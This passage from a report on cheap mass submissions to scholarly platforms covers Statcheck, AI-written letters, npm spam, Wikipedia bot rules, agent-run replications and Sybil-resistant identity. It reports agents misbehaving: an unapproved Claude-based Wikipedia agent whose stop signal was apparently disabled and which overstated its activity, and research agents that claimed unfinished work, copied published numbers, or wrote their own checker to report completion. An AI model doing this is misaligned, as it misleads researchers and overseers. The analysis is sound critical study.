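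Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), who developed and studied the program, answered that they had tested its accuracy against manual checks and published its shortcomings. They also had a good argument for going public, which was that writing to authors privately about errors had never led to a documented correction. In a separate letter, Hartgerink (2016) pointed out that authors could reply on PubPeer, and that one team had found two real mistakes thanks to the report. He was rescanning the papers with a newer version after learning that the old one misread a certain kind of result in 151 of them. That is only 0.3% of the papers, but the figure covers this one bug and not all false alarms.

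Even a very accurate program would produce many false reports at this scale. Bishop said she would accept a check that was right 99% of the time. If Statcheck wrongly flagged 1% of correct results, and these mistakes were independent, a faultless paper with 13 results would have a 12% chance of at least one false flag. Among 25,000 such papers, about 3,000 would receive a false public report. In practice the mistakes would cluster in papers with corrected p-values, so fewer authors would be affected, but each would face more false flags.

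Hartgerink was right that private letters had failed, but that didn't justify posting the results before the authors had seen them. A few weeks' notice would have kept the public pressure and caught many of the false alarms. The publisher PsychOpen has an even better approach. Since the beginning of 2017, it has run Statcheck on accepted articles and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication, so an author can clear up a false alarm with a short reply.

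Hartgerink gained data for his research and, he hoped, a more accurate literature. Each comment took him almost no effort, while each author had to go back to an old paper and perhaps its raw data. Nobody stopped the flood, which ended because he had a fixed set of papers. PubPeer now warns in its *Frequently asked questions* that it may limit campaigns that make general comments on many papers. Moderators also screen comments from anonymous users and from accounts on a "greylist" before posting them, which can take up to a week. The site still rarely removes a comment, even after a convincing reply from the author.

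### AI-written letters to editors

Researchers write letters to journals to criticise or add to a published paper. Letters are short, usually aren't peer reviewed, and often count as publications on a CV. A chatbot can write one from an abstract in seconds.

Carlos Chaccour and his co-authors became suspicious when someone criticised their malaria paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and cited the team's own earlier work for claims that weren't in it. The writer had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025. *Robot pen pals*, by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, then examined more than 730,000 letters listed in PubMed since 2005. A small group of authors had gone from the bottom 5% of letter writers before 2023 to the top 5% in 2023–2025, largely displacing other writers. *Pandora’s Box*, an editorial on the findings, reports that the group's letters appeared in 1,930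 journals, with 175 letters in *The Lancet* alone.

The timing fits the spread of chatbots, and some of the individual records are hard to explain any other way. McGill University describes one physician's 84 letters on 58 topics and another author's 234 letters in 2024, after none the year before. But the study counted letters and didn't establish how anyone wrote them. Chaccour and colleagues say only that the growth "seems attributable" to generative AI, while *Pandora's Box* states that the letter writers used chatbots.

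The journal *Neurosurgical Review* got so many of these submissions that it stopped accepting letters and commentaries in the autumn of 2024. By 10 February 2025 it had retracted 129 papers that year, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025). Researchers at Saveetha University in India had written 87 of the retracted commentaries, and two people there had written 35. One of the two, Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, objected that retraction is meant for serious misconduct such as invented data, and that failing to disclose AI help is a procedural oversight. This objection is less persuasive for dozens of commentaries in one journal than for a single useful letter polished by a chatbot, because the volume suggests that nobody had thought much about the papers under discussion.

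The medical education journal *PRiMER* requires authors to state that they haven't used generative AI to create their text, but this did not help. *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing* (Morley, Kost and colleagues, 2025) describes a letter that carried this statement and that three AI detectors rated between 46% and 100% machine-written. Detectors that disagree this much are poor evidence. The letter writers' ORCID profiles were more revealing, since they listed nearly 100 highly critical letters across unrelated fields. The editors could see this only because the writers had kept using the same identifiers, presumably to get credit for every letter.

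In *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, Pandey (2026) proposes that submission systems use the ORCID record to flag anyone with ten or more letters in a year. The flag would only prompt an editor to read the letter more closely, because statisticians and methodologists can have good reasons to write many. Pandey also proposes that journals publish a letter only with a reply from the original authors. This protects readers and may deter people who don't want an expert to answer them in public, but it adds to the work each letter causes. If a reply takes three hours, one person's 84 letters would take 252 hours of other researchers' time, more than six working weeks.

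### Accounts on Moltbook and packages on npm

Outside science, two recent floods show what happens when creating an account or an entry is free. Within days of its launch, the social network Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, which got into the site's exposed database in early 2026, found that they belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents one person could register, so a short script could create them in bulk. The owners gained little beyond attention and the appearance of a larger crowd. Moltbook also had no reliable way to tell whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person running a script.

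Financial rewards prompted the second flood. A project called tea.xyz set out to reward open-source programmers with cryptocurrency tokens, based partly on how many other software packages depended on theirs. A dependency is roughly like a citation, since it indicates that somebody found the earlier work useful. People responded by uploading packages to npm, the main registry for JavaScript, that contained little or no useful code, many of which listed one another as dependencies. In November 2025 Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 packages linked to the scheme.

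These packages were easier to identify than a false paper because they contained a file linking them to the account due to receive the tokens. Investigators could use that link to trace one package to thousands of others. Amazon's researchers worked with the Open Source Security Foundation to list the packages as malicious. That helped clean up the registry, but npm didn't control the reward, so it couldn't remove the incentive for the flood. A research platform that pays bounties, as AgentArxiv does, at least controls both the entries and the reward, and can withhold payment until somebody has checked the entry.

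### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has allowed automated editors since 2002, much longer than any scholarly platform. A bot's operator first describes the task to a group of experienced volunteers and asks for approval. The group usually allows a short, monitored trial before it decides. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an approved bot should make about one edit every ten seconds, or every five seconds for urgent work. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval, and many operators also provide a page where other editors can switch the bot off.

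An approved bot's account gets a flag that lifts some technical limits and hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes, so people see them less often. If neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years, the bot loses its flag and the operator has to apply again.

A limit of one edit every ten seconds still allows 8,640 edits a day, so it does little to hold down volume. High volume can be acceptable if the community has agreed to it. By 2014, Sverker Johansson's program Lsjbot had written 2.7 million short articles on the Swedish Wikipedia and two others, mostly about living things and places. It wrote up to about 10,000 a day. Lsjbot filled templates from databases and used no language model, so an editor who checked a few dozen articles could learn a good deal about the rest.

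AI agents don't fit these rules very well, as a dispute in March 2026 showed. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of the month and created several articles, mainly about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who review new articles recognised AI writing and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Claude. It had no bot approval, and an editor blocked it.

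Editors also tried to stop the agent directly with a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude. The agent went quiet when one editor posted the string, but when another tried it about a week later, it had no effect. The agent instead used its talk page, the only page it could still edit, to file a complaint about the editors' conduct. One editor found signs in the agent's public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. A stop signal is a weak safeguard if the operator can disable it. The block worked because Wikipedia controlled it, and administrators later extended it to the talk page.

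The agent's own account was unreliable. In a blog post that Gizmodo quotes, it said it had been "editing at scale" and had been active for weeks before anyone flagged it. The Wikipedian's dates put that period at a few days at most, and its report describes a pace like a human editor's. That pace is a problem for the bot policy because speed is one of the main signs of an unapproved bot. The agent also named its supposed operator without being asked, and editors couldn't be sure the name was right.

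TomWikiAssist was at least open about being an agent once challenged. On 19 March editors reported a second account, HermeneuticMind, that made AI-generated edits across many articles, used home internet connections to hide its location, and ignored warnings until it was blocked. That month, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or to translate. The ban gives editors a clear reason to remove such text, but they still have to recognise it.

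### Where the cases agree and where science differs

| Flood | What the writer gained | Cost to file | Cost to check | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo ghosts | Probably working DOIs for fake journals | Free account, AI-written text | Seconds, once someone knew what to look for | No known action |
| Statcheck | Research data, corrected papers | Almost nothing per comment | Each author's time | The set of papers ran out |
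| AI-written letters | Publications for a CV | A few minutes | An editor's time, often a reply from the authors | One journal closed to all letters |
| Moltbook accounts | Attention | Almost nothing | No reliable check | No known limit at the time |
| npm packages | Hope of tokens | Almost nothing | Low, after investigators found the link to the reward | Removal of listed packages |
| TomWikiAssist | Unclear | An agent's running costs | Several volunteers' time | A block by administrators |

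In all six cases, filing took the writer little effort, and other people had to do most of the checking. Good intentions did little to change this. Statcheck's comments were more useful than the ghost papers, but the psychologists who had to recheck old results hadn't agreed to the work either.

Single entries also looked ordinary, such as one Zenodo record with an unfamiliar journal or one critical letter about sample size. Investigators found the floods by comparing entries that shared a journal, an author or a payment account. This suggests that platforms should keep such links and let outsiders search them. TomWikiAssist is the exception, because volunteers recognised its writing from a handful of articles, but this will get harder as models write better.

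Wikipedia's experience applies only partly to science. Editors can learn a lot from a trial of a bot that will repeat one narrow task, such as fixing a common misspelling. A research agent may analyse survey data one day and test a chemistry claim the next, so 50 good reports are weaker evidence that the 51st will be good. Platforms could instead approve agents for a specific kind of entry, such as rerunning published code with a fixed tool, and require a new trial when the operator changes the model.

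Wikipedia can also undo a bad edit in seconds, so the next reader sees the repaired page. A scientific entry is meant to last. Its DOI stays registered, other databases copy its metadata, and Google Scholar has kept counting citations from papers that no longer exist. Wikipedia can therefore let most people edit before anyone checks their changes, but a repository that does the same may be left with false entries it can't fully remove.

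## How reliable are replication reports written by agents?

A repository that can't fully remove a false entry can still warn readers that it failed to replicate. Replications are scarce because they are slow and earn researchers little credit. Agents could run far more of them, but a wrong replication report is also a false entry, and it can harm authors whose work was sound.

### The case for automated replication

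Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose testing every computational paper when it is published. They point out that the Many Labs project replicated fewer than 30 psychology studies in several years, while researchers publish about 3 million papers a year. In their plan, four agents check each paper that an author uploads to a journal. One extracts the results, another runs the authors' code and compares the output with those results, a third looks for coding errors, and the last tries reasonable alternative analyses. Each part of the analysis gets a green, amber or red badge, which editors and authors see before publication and readers see afterwards.

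The timing is probably the best part of the plan. Before publication, authors still have their code and data at hand and can fix a mistake quietly, and nobody has yet built on the result.

The savings are less certain. The proposed pilot would cost $10 million over three years and check 15,000 papers, or about $667 each. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, put the average cost of reproducing a study at about $365 across ten top economics journals, and the American Economic Association's spending on such checks at about $750 per article. Later checks should cost much less than the pilot's because its budget includes building the system, but they will save money only if people don't have to redo them.

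### Rerunning the authors' code

The Institute for Replication ran the largest comparison of people and AI at this task, described in the same paper by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues. At seven events in 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a social science paper with the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two further checks. Human-only teams couldn't use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

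| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The journal accepted the paper in 2026, but the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The result for AI-assisted teams may be less dated. These teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, possibly because people look less closely at code after a chatbot has explained it to them.

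Newer agents do much better at running code. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two of them 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Claude got every task right for 78% of the papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 36%. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because of a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the author's computer. Both models now have successors, so the gap between them may have closed. The tasks were easier than real ones because the researchers had left out papers whose code didn't work and results that changed from one run to the next.

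A good agent also needs a procedure that keeps track of what it changed. *VERITAS* (Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, 2026) presents one that works with existing coding agents. It extracts a paper's claims, runs the method, fixes problems, and judges each claim against the output. It then returns the repaired code, a score that weights the claims by importance, and a log that rates every fix by severity. On 65 papers in computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics, VERITAS beat two strong Claude Code setups on every measure, with all three running the same model. The log may be more useful than the score, because an author can use it to check whether the agent corrected a file path or altered the analysis.

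The 65 papers came from two existing test sets, CORE-Bench and the astrophysics collection *ReplicationBench* (2025). CORE-Bench takes its papers from CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit ready-to-run code, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that this favours projects that were already reproducible. According to *ReplicatorBench*, all the CORE-Bench papers are reproducible. Such a test can measure how often an agent fails a sound paper, but not how often it would notice an unsound one. *ReplicatorBench* includes both kinds. Human teams had already tested its 39 claims on new data, and 20 met the criteria for a successful replication.

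### Working from the paper alone

Many papers come without usable code, so an agent has to rebuild the experiment from the description. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested agents on this task with 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agents worked in each field's specialised software and submitted a complete workflow. The evaluators then deleted the outputs, reran everything, and scored only what the rerun produced.

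The ten setups included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The best of them fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, meaning it scored above 90% on each, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any setup. Average scores ranged from 28% to 59%, so agents often reproduced a good part of a result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the criteria that needed scientific interpretation, although it was also one of the models being tested.

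Experts had already built a working reproduction for every task, so if the best agent had treated each shortfall as evidence against the paper, it would have wrongly faulted 80 papers. An agent can also wrongly report a successful replication, because a simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers for the wrong physical system.

Judging reproducibility by reading the paper, without running anything, would take much less work. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro do this for 213 articles from *ReScience C*, a journal of replications, and compared its ratings with the results of human replication attempts. They report an accuracy of 61% on a four-level scale. The ratings were off by slightly more than one level on average, and nearly all the errors were too optimistic.

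These two figures are hard to reconcile if 61% means exact agreement. The other 39% of ratings would have to be wrong by about 2.7 levels on average, when the largest possible error is 3. More likely, the 61% is an average over four yes-or-no judgements, one for each level. Random guessing would then score 62.5%, and 61% would mean exact agreement on only about 22% of papers. The system's F1 score of only 12%, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned ratings, fits this reading. Ratings like these might help an editor spot missing details, but they shouldn't count as replication reports.

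### Open research is a different test

An agent that replicates a paper has a published result to compare with, a method to follow, and a natural stopping point. In open research, nobody knows the answer yet, so the agent also has to work out which experiment would settle the question.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 open research problems from scientists, nearly all of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own paper and listed the conditions it would have to meet. Nine agents wrote a paper on each problem. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

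None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it hadn't done. Only three models passed the integrity check on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

The grading was very strict, with one failed item enough to fail the whole integrity check, so the 114 failures are not necessarily cases of fraud. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 98% of the individual items, but its lead deserves some caution because it was also the judge.

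The result leaves open whether agents can replicate papers, which is a narrower task. But a replication report also has to describe truthfully what the agent ran, and many of the submissions failed to do this. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion checker based on the same schedule. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. A statement in a replication report that all checks passed is therefore weak evidence if the agent wrote the checks.

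### Five ways a report can be wrong

An agent that can see a paper's published results may copy them instead of reproducing them. Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues set were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Claude and Codex did this every time when they had only the replication files. When they also had the paper, Claude's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to take the published numbers from the PDF. These rates are rough, since each agent ran the ten tasks three times, and Claude gave 11 wrong answers out of 30 and Codex three. The problem is still serious because a copied number matches the paper exactly and so looks like an excellent replication.

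Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and pick the results closest to the paper. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was then 70% for Claude and 60% for Codex, which they present as large falls from 100% and 90%. But the agents also had the paper in this test, and Claude had already scored only 63.3% with the paper and the ordinary prompt. The added instructions seem to have lowered Codex's accuracy, while having the paper was enough to lower Claude's.

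On CORE-Bench's social science papers, Claude and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors, but 88.9% and 76.5% respectively when these were hidden. They may have looked up or remembered some answers when the papers were identified, although this information may also have helped them get the code running. A platform can reduce copying by hiding the reported results until the run is over, or by deleting the outputs and rerunning the workflow, as *PAPERBENCHX* does.

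An agent can also produce a result that looks right with a method that doesn't test the paper's claim. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to recreate a figure removed from a paper. One paper tested whether a system could learn skills through exploration and use them on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the system a ready-made library of the skills it needed, so the system didn't have to learn anything. For another paper, GPT-5.5 steered a neural network towards the expected pattern and then selected a saved version that showed it.

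Falck and colleagues chose these runs because their own agent, Faraday, had beaten the other two by the widest margins, so the runs are not typical. Even experts find it hard to agree on what a faithful replication looks like. When pairs of experts ranked the same attempts, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.30, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers had picked tasks on which two automated judges disagreed, so experts may agree more on ordinary tasks.

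An agent's replication can test a different claim from the original. Another figure in the same study showed how well a model of atomic forces performed at high temperatures after training at low ones. GPT-5.5 generated both sets of data with a function that had no temperature setting, so the data lacked the temperature change shown on the figure's axis. The result could not support or refute the original claim. Scaling an experiment down carries a milder form of this risk, since an effect that appears in a large model may be absent in a small one.

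An agent may report a false failure, in which a sound result doesn't replicate because of a bug in the agent's code, a missing package or a detail left out of the paper. In the Institute for Replication's trial, the organisers had reproduced every selected result before the events, so the 22 AI-led teams that failed to do so would have been wrong to blame the paper.

Copying and changing the method both lead to false successes, but an agent can also reach one honestly by running a paper's faulty code unchanged. The numbers match because the agent repeated the original mistake. This is a false success only if the report claims that the finding is true, not just that the code gives the published numbers.

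A single pass-or-fail verdict can't distinguish these cases, so a report should state which claim the agent tested, whether the code ran, what the agent changed, and whether the numbers matched. It should also allow an "inconclusive" result, for example when the agent couldn't install a package.

### How many reports of failure would be false?

Like Statcheck, a fairly accurate agent can still accuse many innocent authors. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 papers are sound, and that an agent wrongly fails 10% of the sound papers and catches 80% of the unsound ones (these error rates are only illustrative). The agent would fail 310 papers, 70 of which are sound.

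| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unsound papers | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The agent is right about 870 of the 1,000 papers (87%). But 70 of its 310 reports of failure (23%) are false, as are about 9% of its reports of success.

In general, if *s* is the share of papers that are sound, *f* the share of sound papers that the agent wrongly fails, and *d* the share of unsound papers that it catches, the share of failure reports that are false is

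*sf* / (*sf* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

The share of failure reports that are false grows as more claims are reproducible, so the same agent's failure reports deserve less trust in fields with more reproducible work. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) checked 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and reproduced over 85% of the claims. With *s* at 0.85, 41% of the same agent's failure reports would be false, and with *s* at 0.95, 70% would be.

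The right value of *s* also depends on what "sound" means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects several rates from earlier work:

- In large projects that replicated published findings, 36% of tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics held up.
- Researchers who asked the authors of 204 *Science* papers for data and code could reproduce the results of 26%.
- A researcher who tried to rebuild 255 machine learning papers from the text succeeded with 63.5%.

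None of these figures measures how often findings are true in general. A paper can fail to reproduce because its authors lost the data, and a finding that reproduces perfectly can still be a fluke. Most of the claims in the 110 economics and political science articles reproduced, but only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in further checks.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. This could mean that the agent found about 44 flawed papers, or that it often misunderstood sound ones. To find out, someone would have to run the same agent on papers known to be correct and count how often it still raises concerns.

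### When do two agents count as two replications?

Requiring a second agent to agree would reduce the 70 false accusations. If the two agents made their mistakes independently, only seven sound papers would fail both replications, along with 192 unsound ones. The share of accusations that are false would drop from 23% to about 4%, but the pair would miss 108 unsound papers instead of 60.

As with panels of AI reviewers, most of the improvement disappears if the agents share their mistakes. Suppose half of the 70 papers leave out a detail that every agent guesses wrongly. Those 35 papers would fail both tests no matter how many agents took part, and about two more would fail by chance. If the agents still caught the same 192 unsound papers, about 16% of the joint accusations would be false.

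When an agent reruns another agent's code on the same data, it repeats almost any error in the original study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer agent reran five papers written by other agents and reproduced the reported numbers every time. One regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original. The main problems were in the interpretation. One draft had used the same database both as the ground truth and as the source of the labels being checked, and another had put the largest of four estimates in its abstract. The reviewer found these problems by reading the drafts critically, since more reruns would only have given the same numbers.

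Repeated runs are still useful for showing how stable an agent's judgement is. A separate system also called *VERITAS* (2026) tests medical hypotheses using measurements from scans. Its developers repeated two analyses 100 times each. A simple comparison of heart function gave the correct verdict every time. For a harder analysis of brain tumour survival, 68 runs finished and the verdict was right 37.7% of the time. Someone who saw only one of these runs could not have known how unstable the verdict was. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but runs may also agree because the agent keeps making the same mistake.

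A second replication adds little unless something important changes. An agent could write new code from the paper without seeing the original code, which might expose a programming error. A different underlying model might interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. New data would give the strongest test, but the models in *ReplicatorBench* (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) had trouble finding suitable data, though they could design and run an analysis well. Those models are old now, and newer ones may search better. But about half of the studies were experiments, and replicating those with new data requires new participants, not just a better search.

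A platform should therefore group replication reports by the code, data and model behind them. If ten agents run the authors' script, their reports amount to one reproduction and some evidence that the script works on different computers, although SOTAVerified's score would count all ten.

### What an accused author needs

If journals adopted automated replication, it would soon wrongly fail many sound papers. At the illustrative rates above, Brodeur and Barbarioli's pilot of 15,000 papers would wrongly fail 1,050 sound ones. They also want US science agencies to require verification badges for new and extended grants from the third year. A researcher given a false red badge could then lose funding as well as reputation.

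Replicators can also have a reason to find fault. *Replication Games*, a retrospective on the kind of event the Institute for Replication runs, suggests inviting only teams with a record of good work to a prestigious follow-up event, but warns that such rewards could tempt people to "break" a famous paper with an unfair analysis. An operator who wants attention for an agent has much the same temptation. The ICML contest rewarded confirmations and refutations equally, but outside a contest, refuting a famous paper will usually attract more interest than confirming it.

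A paper's authors are well placed to catch a bad replication. For four papers, Falck and colleagues showed Faraday's work to the original authors, who praised parts of it but also pointed out simplifications that didn't make sense, such as a test problem that was probably too easy. Someone who knows the experiment can often spot such problems in a few minutes, while an outside editor might need days.

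The plan to return results to authors before publication is therefore a good one, and it should also apply to papers already in print. The platform would send the author the report, the code and the list of changes, then wait a few weeks before posting a failure, as Hartgerink should have done with Statcheck. It should write that the result "did not reproduce in this run", which is true even if the agent was at fault, and post the author's reply beside the report.

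Authors shouldn't be able to block a report that their study failed to replicate, because they also have an interest in the outcome and some will never reply. If an author disputes the failure, a person who knows the field should look at the specific disagreement, such as whether the agent used the right sample. This would take much less time than repeating the whole study. If no author replies, the platform can post the report with a note saying so, but only after a person has checked that the agent tested the right claim and that its own setup didn't cause the failure.

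## How can a platform know who is behind an agent?

A platform can group citations, reviews and replication reports by operator only if it can tell which agents have the same operator. Most platforms can't, though they can usually tell whether two entries come from the same account, which is easier to establish but much less useful.

### What a token or key proves

An access token works like a password that the agent sends with each request. A private signing key stays with the agent, which uses it to sign each entry, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. Either way, the platform learns that whoever filed this entry has the same secret as whoever filed the last one.

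The person using an agent's access token may not be its original operator. Moltbook's exposed database contained about 1.5 million access tokens, and anyone with one of them could have edited or deleted that agent's posts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. An agent can also change while its token stays the same. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, notes that an attacker can insert new instructions into an agent's prompt without altering the underlying model. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype meant to solve both problems. The operator unlocks the agent with a biometric check, and a cryptographic proof establishes which program ran.

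Even a secret that never leaks doesn't show that its holder is a distinct person, or a competent or honest one. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report from STM, an international association of scientific publishers, uses a bank card as an analogy. A PIN shows that someone owns an account, while a credit history shows how they have handled money. STM prefers a verified identity with no publication record to an impressive record that nobody can link to a person, because the identity at least gives the publisher someone to hold accountable.

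### Why extra identities are hard to prevent

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the problem its name, considers a network with no central authority to certify identities. A computer on such a network can check a new participant's identity only by testing that participant directly or by relying on others it has already accepted. Douceur proved that both methods fail under realistic conditions.

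A direct test sets a task that one party couldn't do several times over, such as a hard computing puzzle. If each new account must solve a puzzle that takes a cheap laptop an hour, an operator with 20 times the computing power can pass as 20 laptops. In general, an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest user can present *ρ* identities if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If people can register whenever they like, as on any ordinary website, one laptop can open 24 accounts a day for as long as its owner wants.

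Vouching has a similar weakness. If a network admits anyone whom *q* members vouch for, an operator who gets *q* accounts in can use them to admit any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even one weak computer can gain several identities by passing the test for one group of *q* members, then for the next group under a new name, and so on. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it ends up with 100/5 = 20 identities.

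A journal or repository has a central office, but this helps only if the office knows which accounts belong to the same person. An office that registers people by email doesn't know this, so it relies on email providers and universities to tell people apart. Douceur warned that this kind of reliance is fragile, because a change in the outside system can undermine the platform's security. For example, university email aliases let impostors into OpenReview.

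*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. It adds that the authority must ensure each person gets exactly one certificate, and that Douceur offered no method for this. A more realistic aim is to make each extra identity hard to obtain.

### Can a reputation score tell the difference?

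Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a platform that lets anyone in cannot rely on a symmetric reputation score to expose fake accounts. As Traupman explains, a score is symmetric if relabelling the accounts does not change it. Such a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who gave them.

If five honest reviewers all give one another top ratings, an operator can create five agents that do the same. The two groups then look identical, so a symmetric formula must give them identical scores. A more complicated pattern of ratings doesn't help, because the operator can copy that too. The only symmetric formula that avoids this problem gives every account the same score, which makes it useless.

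A long history of good behaviour isn't enough either. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) points out that fake accounts can behave well at first and attack later, doing far more damage than their earlier good behaviour was worth. An agent could file 50 honest replication reports with little effort, then use its standing to get one important false report accepted.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that scores can resist the attack if they start from particular trusted accounts. Trust then flows outwards from these accounts, and the score must meet a condition. Roughly, an operator mustn't be able to increase the trust that arrives by adding accounts along a route or by splitting one route into several. A measure based on maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes of limited width, satisfies this for the total weight an operator can collect. If *H* is the set of honest accounts, *S* the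 operator's accounts, and *c*(*h*, *s*) the most weight that honest account *h* will lend to account *s*, then

total weight of *S* ≤ the sum of *c*(*h*, *s*) over all *h* in *H* and *s* in *S*.

Suppose an editor trusts two reviewers, and one of them gives one vote's worth of trust to an operator's first agent. The operator can create 19 more agents that trust one another completely, but all 20 together still have at most one vote. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes using the same bound to limit how much money an agent can lose to fake sellers.

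This protection gives honest newcomers a weight of zero, the same as fakes, if no trusted reviewer knows them. Somebody also has to choose the trusted accounts, and in a small field the choice could favour one school of thought.

### Twenty agents against five reviewers

Suppose one operator runs 20 agents on a platform that also has five honest reviewers, each working alone. A weak paper comes in. The agents all give it 9 out of 10 and recommend acceptance, while the honest reviewers all give it 3 and recommend rejection.

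| Way of counting | Recommend acceptance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| By agent | 20 of 25 (80%) | 7.8 |
| By operator | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4.0 |

Choosing reviewers at random barely helps if the platform draws from the list of agents. When it draws three reviewers from the 25, the operator has a majority 91% of the time. If the platform instead draws three operators and then one agent from each, that operator never has more than one of the three votes.

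Counting votes by operator works only if the platform knows that the 20 agents belong to the same operator. If that operator can pass as five separate people, the vote is tied, and with six, the operator wins. Identity checks can therefore be compared by how hard it is for a cheat to get six identities and for an honest newcomer to get one.

### Endorsement by an established author

An institutional email address used to be enough for a newcomer to post on arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule is mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, newcomers may qualify automatically, without requesting an endorsement, if they have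 an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. This covers many students who have published with a supervisor.

arXiv requires only one endorsement, so by Douceur's argument a single dishonest endorser could admit any number of fake accounts, which could then admit more. arXiv slows this down by requiring endorsers to have written several papers in the field, each at least three months old. It can also suspend an endorser.

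arXiv asks endorsers only to know the author or look at the paper, and to check that it suits the subject, without refereeing it. Monperrus, one of the creators of the artificial author Rachel So, asks strangers seeking endorsement for a full draft and runs it through an automated AI review. That saves time, but fabricated papers did well with AI reviewers in *BadScientist*, so a well-written fake might pass. An endorsement also checks the author only once, so an endorsed author can later give an agent the account.

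### ORCID records and institutional checks

The preprint server SocArXiv requires the submitting author to have a public ORCID record under the same name that appears on the paper and the account. Researchers create these records themselves, so a cheat could easily create six. SocArXiv's team accept that the rule isn't foolproof and mainly hope the extra step will deter scammers. The rule may be more useful for tracing abuse afterwards, as ORCID records helped to do with the AI-written letters to journals.

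ORCID can provide stronger evidence through "trust markers", which are items that an employer, funder or publisher has added to the record. A forger then needs a dishonest organisation as well as a false name, and ORCID can expel an organisation that knowingly makes false claims. But people early in their careers have few markers.

STM asked 12 publishers which tactics they saw most often when they investigated fraud, and the publishers gave educated guesses rather than counts. A fake address from a free email service came first, and STM suggests that requiring a confirmed institutional identity would be one defence. Dishonest people using their own email addresses came second, and identity checks wouldn't prevent that. Stolen institutional addresses came eighth out of ten, but fraudsters have little reason to steal a university account while a free one works, and the OpenReview impostors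 got university addresses when they needed them.

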